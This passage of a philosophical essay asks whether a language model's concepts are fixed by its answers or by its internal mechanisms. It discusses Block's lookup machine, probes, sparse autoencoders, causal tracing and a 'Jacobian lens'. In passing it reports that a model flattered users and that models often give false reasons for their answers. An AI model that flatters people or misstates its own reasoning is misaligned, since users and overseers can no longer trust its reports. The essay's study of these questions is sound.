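Millière and Buckner describe a bold version of this view, from Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever. People say that a chatbot answered their question, and they mean it literally. Answering a question involves having beliefs and intending to reply. Cappelen and Dever therefore argue that whatever justifies saying that a model answers also justifies crediting it with beliefs and intentions, and that we don't need to know its mechanism to do so.

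But people easily talk this way. Block recalls Joseph Weizenbaum's 1960s program of about 200 lines, which imitated a psychiatrist by looking for key words. Anyone who typed "My father is afraid of everybody" got a stock reply about fathers. Weizenbaum's secretary asked him to leave the room so she could talk to the program in private. An interpretationist can say that the program stops fitting the pattern as soon as someone tests it properly, but Block's own example is a machine that keeps fitting the pattern under such tests.

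### Block's machine

Block imagines programmers who list every string of sentences that someone could type in an hour. They keep only those strings that read as a conversation in which one party always replies sensibly. To give that party a consistent character, they write the replies that Block's Aunt Bertha might give. The machine then works like this:

1. Someone types a sentence, A.
2. The machine finds the stored strings that begin with A, picks one at random and types its second sentence, B.
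3. The person types C.
4. The machine finds the strings that begin with A, B and C, picks one and types its fourth sentence, and so on.

The machine can talk sensibly about anything for an hour, but Block says it "has the intelligence of a toaster". If it makes a clever pun, one of the programmers thought of the pun.

Block allows the programmers to use a psychological theory that tells them exactly what Aunt Bertha would say. The machine then has the same profile for "dog" as she does, at least for every case that fits into an hour, and the description "uses 'dog' for domestic dogs" predicts its answers as well as it predicts hers. But the machine outputs "yes" for the animal on the lead only because somebody stored a "yes" there, and it would still have done so if the programmers had stored "no" for every other dog. Aunt Bertha's answers presumably share some underlying cause. Her concept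 of a dog, or the programmers', explains why the machine's answers form a pattern, but the machine can produce them without such a concept.

One objection is that the machine is impossibly large. Block takes an estimate of 10³⁰ grammatical sentences of 20 words, supposes that 10¹⁵ of them make sense, and allows 100 sentences for an hour. That gives (10¹⁵)¹⁰⁰ = 10¹⁵⁰⁰ strings, far more than the number of particles in the universe. He replies that behaviourists were trying to say what intelligence *is*, so a merely conceivable machine is enough to refute them. It is also enough to refute anyone who says that a profile *constitutes* a concept. Someone who treats a profile only as evidence can disregard the machine, because no real system could produce such a rich pattern from a list. Critics could amend the definition to exclude systems that make such enormous searches, but Block points out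 that they would then be admitting that internal processing matters.

*Behaviorism and psychologism* argues that the machine lacks intelligence because of its linguistic behaviour, not, as Block claims, because of its internal processes. That may be true of conversation in general, but the programmers can copy any verdict on "dog" that they can foresee, so it is hard to see what telling difference in behaviour there could be.

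Language models are not machines of Block's kind. Millière and Buckner point out that models memorise some of their training text word for word, but can memorise only a limited amount and also produce text that never occurred in training. A model might still answer a few famous questions from memory, such as the one about the woman and the stopped clock, and work out the rest. Its answers alone may not show which ones it remembered and which it worked out.

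### Lewis's Karl

In his paper on interpretability, Chalmers distinguishes *behavioural interpretability*, which explains what an AI system does from its inputs and outputs, from *mechanistic interpretability*, which explains it from the system's internal mechanisms. Davidson and Lewis differ in the same way. Davidson's interpreter has only a person's behaviour to go on, while the interpreter in Lewis's 1974 version of the problem has all the physical facts. Block's machine would fool Davidson's interpreter, but Lewis's would see that it takes its answers from a list.

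Lewis said that his problem wasn't a real-life task, because nobody has all the facts about another person's brain. But researchers can have nearly all the facts about a network, because they can record its weights, its training history and its *activations*, the numbers it computes while processing a text. Chalmers calls the project of inferring a network's beliefs and goals from these facts *computational* interpretation.

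He thinks that finding a model's concepts would be only part of the job. The concepts *kill* and *humans* are active both in "Kill humans" and in "Don't kill humans", and a model could represent either sentence as a belief, a goal or a mere supposition. The same is true of much tamer verdicts. A log of what led a model to call the fallen tree a bridge might read:

- Judges: villagers cross the tree every day.
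- Judges: nobody built it.
- Judges (credence 0.7): it is a bridge.
- Goal: to answer truthfully.

Chalmers calls producing such records *thought logging*. He says no broad and reliable techniques for it exist yet, and he expects the work to take decades.

Chalmers thinks talk of judgements and goals adds something even if the network's calculations account for every answer. He accepts that an account based on those calculations is possible in principle and may predict better. But people could hardly follow it, it wouldn't explain why the model answered as it did, and it might miss what many different calculations have in common. His argument is much like the interpretationists' case for patterns, except that he also looks for the patterns inside the machine.

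### What makes an internal state about dogs

Nothing in a network's activations is labelled "dog". Chalmers finds two principles behind most theories of what an internal state represents:

- **Information**: a state represents whatever it carries information about. Certain cells in the visual system represent edges because they fire when there is an edge in view.
- **Use**: a state represents dogs if it leads to further processing and behaviour that suit dogs.

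Information concerns a state's causes, while use concerns its effects. Many theorists now combine the two, much as they do causal and inferential accounts of content.

Both principles make mistakes hard to explain. Suppose flies usually set off a certain state in a frog's brain, and bees sometimes do too. If the state represents whatever sets it off, it represents *flies or bees* and is never wrong. Karl's "Hund" raised the same problem when he saw the fox. The usual remedy is to ask what evolution or training selected the state to detect.

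Millière and Buckner explain how researchers could apply these ideas to grammar. A model has to continue sentences such as "The keys to the cabinet", where the verb should be "are" even though "cabinet" is singular. To find out whether the model represents the subject as singular or plural, researchers can run three tests:

1. They train a simple classifier, called a *probe*, to tell from the activations whether the subject is singular or plural, and check it on new sentences. This tests for information.
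2. They remove the information about number from the activations, leave the rest alone, and see whether the verbs stop agreeing. This tests for use.
3. They find a sentence with a singular subject for which the model wrongly chooses a plural verb. If the probe reads the subject as plural there, they shift the activations towards singular. If the model then chooses the right verb, it probably erred because it had represented the subject wrongly.

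Unlike a profile, the third test can show that an answer is a mistake. If researchers could run the same test on "dog", they might find that a model that seemed to use "dog" for foxes had instead mistaken a fox for a dog. They would first have to establish what the state is for, a question that Kripke's sceptic would certainly raise and that Millière and Buckner accept the tests don't settle.

### Probes and the Othello board

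A probe can be very simple. Let **h** be the list of activations at one point in the network. The researchers choose a list of weights **w** and a number b so that the score

**w** · **h** + b

is positive when the text is about dogs and negative otherwise. To intervene, they can replace **h** with **h** + α**w**, which raises the score by α|**w**|². If the score was −3 and |**w**|² is 2, then setting α to 2 brings it to +1, and the probe now reads "dog". They let the network carry on from there and see whether its answer changes. If it doesn't, the probe may have found information that the network never uses.

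In 2023, Kenneth Li and colleagues used probes and interventions to study a network they had trained only on records of moves in Othello, a board game played with black and white pieces. Chalmers reports, as do Millière and Buckner, that the researchers could use probes to determine from the network's activations whether a square held a black piece, a white piece or neither. When they altered the activations so that the probe read white instead of black on square e4, the network produced moves that suited the altered board.

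The network outputs only moves, never the colour of a piece, so this finding goes beyond its profile. It also helps to explain the profile, because the network makes legal moves partly by keeping track of the board in its activations. But later work, which Millière and Buckner also describe, suggests that the network doesn't work out the board by any single consistent method. It seems to have learned a "bag of heuristics", many local rules that sometimes conflict but together usually give the right result. It would therefore have been wrong to infer from the network's legal moves that it had learned one neat procedure.

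The rules of Othello settle what is on each square, but ordinary words have no such rules. To train a probe for "bridge", the experimenter has to label the fallen tree as a bridge or not, and her label comes from her own concept. If she uses the model's verdicts as labels instead, the probe learns to predict the profile she already had, although she gains a state to intervene on. Probes can also pick up the wrong thing. Benjamin Levinstein and Daniel Herrmann tested probes meant to detect whether a model represents a statement as true, and found that the probes did worse than chance on negations of the same statements. According to Millière and Buckner, such a probe may have learned to detect something like "simple, positive sentence found on Wikipedia".

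Most probes also look for one concept at a time, but a belief combines several. Jiahai Feng and colleagues trained one probe to find names in a model's activations, another to find countries, and a third to determine which name goes with which country. Together, the probes could recover a proposition such as "Greg lives in Italy". Chalmers finds this suggestive, but notes that the researchers had to decide beforehand what kinds of fact to look for.

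### Searching without labels

A *sparse autoencoder* needs no labels. It is a small network that turns a model's activations into a much longer list of numbers, nearly all of them zero, and then tries to rebuild the original activations from that list. The aim is for each unit in the list to stand for one thing. In 2024, researchers at Anthropic applied this method to the company's model Claude 3 Sonnet. Their largest autoencoder had 34 million units, of which, by Chalmers's account, only around 100 were active at a time. Just under half of the units seemed to have an interpretation, but Claude produced the interpretations.

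Text about the Golden Gate Bridge and pictures of it activate one unit in Claude. When the researchers amplified its activity, Claude talked about the bridge obsessively. So the unit does fairly well on both information and use. But other bridges can activate it too, so it may stand for the Golden Gate Bridge and sometimes activate by mistake, or it may stand for something broader.

Here the profile may be the better guide. If Claude reliably denies that the Brooklyn Bridge is the Golden Gate Bridge, it can tell them apart, whatever this unit does. The same goes for the 32 boroughs of London. Only a little over half had their own unit, but that is weak evidence that Claude had no concept of the others. Chalmers suggests that a larger autoencoder might find some of the missing units.

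Not every unit is a concept, either. One unit was active when Claude flattered its users, but a person can flatter people without having the concept of flattery.

### The Eiffel Tower in Rome

Researchers use an older method, *causal tracing*, to look for where a network stores a particular fact. In 2022 Kevin Meng and colleagues gave an early model, GPT-J, the words "The Eiffel Tower is in", which it completed with "Paris". They scrambled the activations for "The Eiffel Tower" until the model no longer produced "Paris", then restored the original activations piece by piece to see which ones brought the answer back. Apart from those in the last stage before the output, certain activations in a middle layer had the most effect.

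Researchers then adjusted that layer so that the model said "Rome". The altered model also advised people to fly to Rome to see the Eiffel Tower, which looks more like a changed belief than a changed answer. But further tests gave evidence against this. When researchers gave the model "Rome has a tower called", it didn't continue with "the Eiffel Tower". "Cheese" and "fromage" also behaved quite separately, as if the method had found something about the words and not about cheese. In this case, researchers corrected a claim about what was inside the model by looking at a wider sample of its answers.

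### Concepts that a model could put into words

More recent work has found internal states that seem less bound to one wording. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, which appeared in July 2026, mostly studies Claude Sonnet 4.5. The researchers measured how a small change in the activations at one layer would affect the model's output, now or later in the text, and averaged the result over 1,000 texts. In their notation,

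J = average of ∂h_final / ∂h_layer

where h_layer stands for the activations at that layer and h_final for those at the last layer, from which the model computes its next token. This gives a direction in the activations for every token in the vocabulary. If the activations shift in the "spider" direction, the model becomes readier, on average over many contexts, to say "spider". The researchers call the method the *Jacobian lens*.

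In one test, the researchers gave the model the words "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". The lens showed "spider" in the middle layers, though the word occurs in neither the prompt nor the answer. When they swapped the activity in the "spider" direction with that in the "ant" direction, the answer changed from 8 to 6. They repeated this kind of swap on 50 questions with an unstated middle step, choosing each replacement at random from the same category. The answer changed to match the replacement in 70 per cent of trials with Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and in 54 per cent with the smaller Haiku 4.5.

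The researchers also swapped the answers directly, to check whether the "spider" direction partly encoded "8". Swaps of the middle step took effect earlier in the network than swaps of the answer, by a median of about 17 per cent, as we would expect if the model first identified the animal and then computed its number of legs.

A profile would record the 8 and leave out the spider. We could ask the model how it got to 8, and if it mentioned spiders, the swap would confirm what it said. But Chalmers cites a 2023 study by Miles Turpin and colleagues, which suggests that models often give false reasons for their answers when they write out their reasoning. A model might describe addition the way children learn it at school, because its training text describes it that way, but add by some other method. The lens did find the expected steps when Opus 4.5 worked out (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, showing 21,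 then 42, then 49 at successively later layers.

The researchers also asked Sonnet 4.5, in Chinese, for the opposite of "small". In the middle layers, the lens showed the English words "big" and "bigger". When they swapped these for "long" and "longer", the model answered with the Chinese word for "long". So a state they had identified through English words helped to cause an answer in Chinese, unlike what happened with "cheese" and "fromage". If this holds for other words, a model's matching verdicts in two languages may have a single internal explanation, though this example alone doesn't show how often they do.

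If a model has one concept of France, the same state should help answer many questions about France. The researchers tested this with 16 kinds of question about countries, months, animals and number words. Replacing the state for France with the one for China, for example, should change the model's answers about the capital, the language and the continent. The swaps worked in 76 of 192 trials, and in 101 when the researchers doubled the strength of the swaps. They worked best for countries and poorly for number words, either because the model handles small numbers in some other way or because the lens describes them badly.

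### Saying what a language is and writing in it

Another experiment is particularly relevant to profiles. The researchers gave the model short passages whose language was obvious but never stated, asked it to perform various tasks with them, and swapped one language for another in its activations. The table shows the results of replacing Spanish with French for a Spanish passage.

| What the model had to do | Normal answer | Answer after the swap |
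|---|---|---|
| Name the language | Spanish | French |
| Name a famous author who wrote in it | García Márquez | Victor Hugo |
| Give its word for "hello" | "Hola" | "Bonjour" |
| Name the currency before the euro | Peseta | Franc |
| Continue the passage | In Spanish | In Spanish |
| Say whether the passage changes language, after a French sentence was inserted | Yes | Yes |

The results were much the same across eight passages. The lens showed the name of the language about equally often in all these tasks, but changing the name affected only the first four. The model evidently has to use information about Spanish to write Spanish, but it seems to use that information in a different form. Similarly, the model could continue a sentence with an adjective when the lens did not show the word "adjective". The word appeared once the researchers asked the model what part of speech would come next.

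Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), a summary for general readers, compares this with the difference between thoughts we can describe and the unnoticed work our brains do to control breathing and posture. The comparison comes from a theory of consciousness in neuroscience. Anthropic invited outside comments on the research, including from Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache, who helped develop that theory.

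Carnap's linguist asks Karl whether he would call an animal "Pferd", and takes his answers to show what he means when he uses the word. If a model's verdicts on "bridge" work like its reports on Spanish, the state that explains the verdicts may have little to do with how the model uses "bridge" when it writes a story about a walk. Nobody seems to have tested this. A verdict on the fallen tree might instead be more like a simple classification. When the researchers removed the ten strongest lens directions at each point in the text, the model could still classify sentences as positive or negative and pick the odd one out of a list, though it could hardly answer questions with an unspoken middle step.

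The lens covers only concepts that have a single token of their own, and it labels a state with the word that the state inclines the model to say. The label "dog" doesn't tell us which animals the state covers, or whether the model counts foxes among them. The researchers also split representations of various concepts into a part that the lens directions could describe and a remainder, and the first part accounted for only 6 to 7 per cent of the variation. But when they asked the model to think of something and name it, swapping the first part for that of another concept put the new concept among the model's top five answers in 59 per cent of trials, compared with 5 per cent when they swapped the remainder.

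### One profile and two mechanisms

Suppose two models give the same answers about bridges, with the same probabilities, for every possible prompt. One, the compact model, has a single state that becomes active whenever a description implies that people built or use something to cross a gap, and that state produces every "yes". The other, the patchwork model, has thousands of separate rules, for stone arches, fallen trunks, planks over ditches and so on, that happen to produce the same answers.

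Further training might reveal the difference between the two models, although no question would. If developers trained both to stop calling fallen trees bridges, the compact model would probably also change its answers about other things that people use but didn't build, such as a natural rock arch. The patchwork model might lose only its rule for trunks. Someone could predict these changes from the models' mechanisms but not from their profiles, which describe the models only with their present weights.

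Whether the two models have the same concept of a bridge depends on the theory.

| View | What it says about the two models |
|---|---|
| Carnap in 1955 | The same intension, because they have the same dispositions to respond |
| Davidson | The same beliefs and meanings, if they also behave alike in every other way |
| Lewis | Possibly different, since the interpreter may use facts about the inside |
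| Chalmers | The same primary intension if ideal reflection would lead both to the same judgements |
| Meaning as cognitive role | Different if the role includes steps inside the network, the same if it covers only what the models would write |
| Meaning from the history of the word | The same extension, if both learned the word from the same human text |
| Hattiangadi and Schoubye | Neither model means anything by "bridge" |

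Two models could agree on every prompt they can take and still differ in what better reasoning would lead them to say about longer and stranger cases. The compact model could keep applying its one condition to those cases, while the patchwork model may have no rule that fits them. The models may also differ in functional organisation, which Chalmers thinks primary intensions partly depend on.

Block's argument doesn't imply that the patchwork model lacks the concept, because he doesn't think that every internal difference matters. He imagines Martians who trade with us, write for our journals and enjoy our films. Psychologists then discover that the Martians' minds work quite differently from ours. Perhaps we draw conclusions directly from English sentences, while they first translate the sentences into a logical notation. Block thinks it would be chauvinism to conclude that the Martians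 aren't intelligent. He claims only that some processes, such as looking up a stored reply, don't count as thinking.

The patchwork model falls between a stored list and the compact model. Its rules each cover many descriptions that nobody wrote down in advance, but it doesn't apply a single condition as the compact model does. The Othello network may also fall somewhere in between. Block's machine lacks what he calls the "richness" of processing that intelligence needs. He suggests that this richness may involve applying abstract principles, and says he wishes he could say more about what it is.
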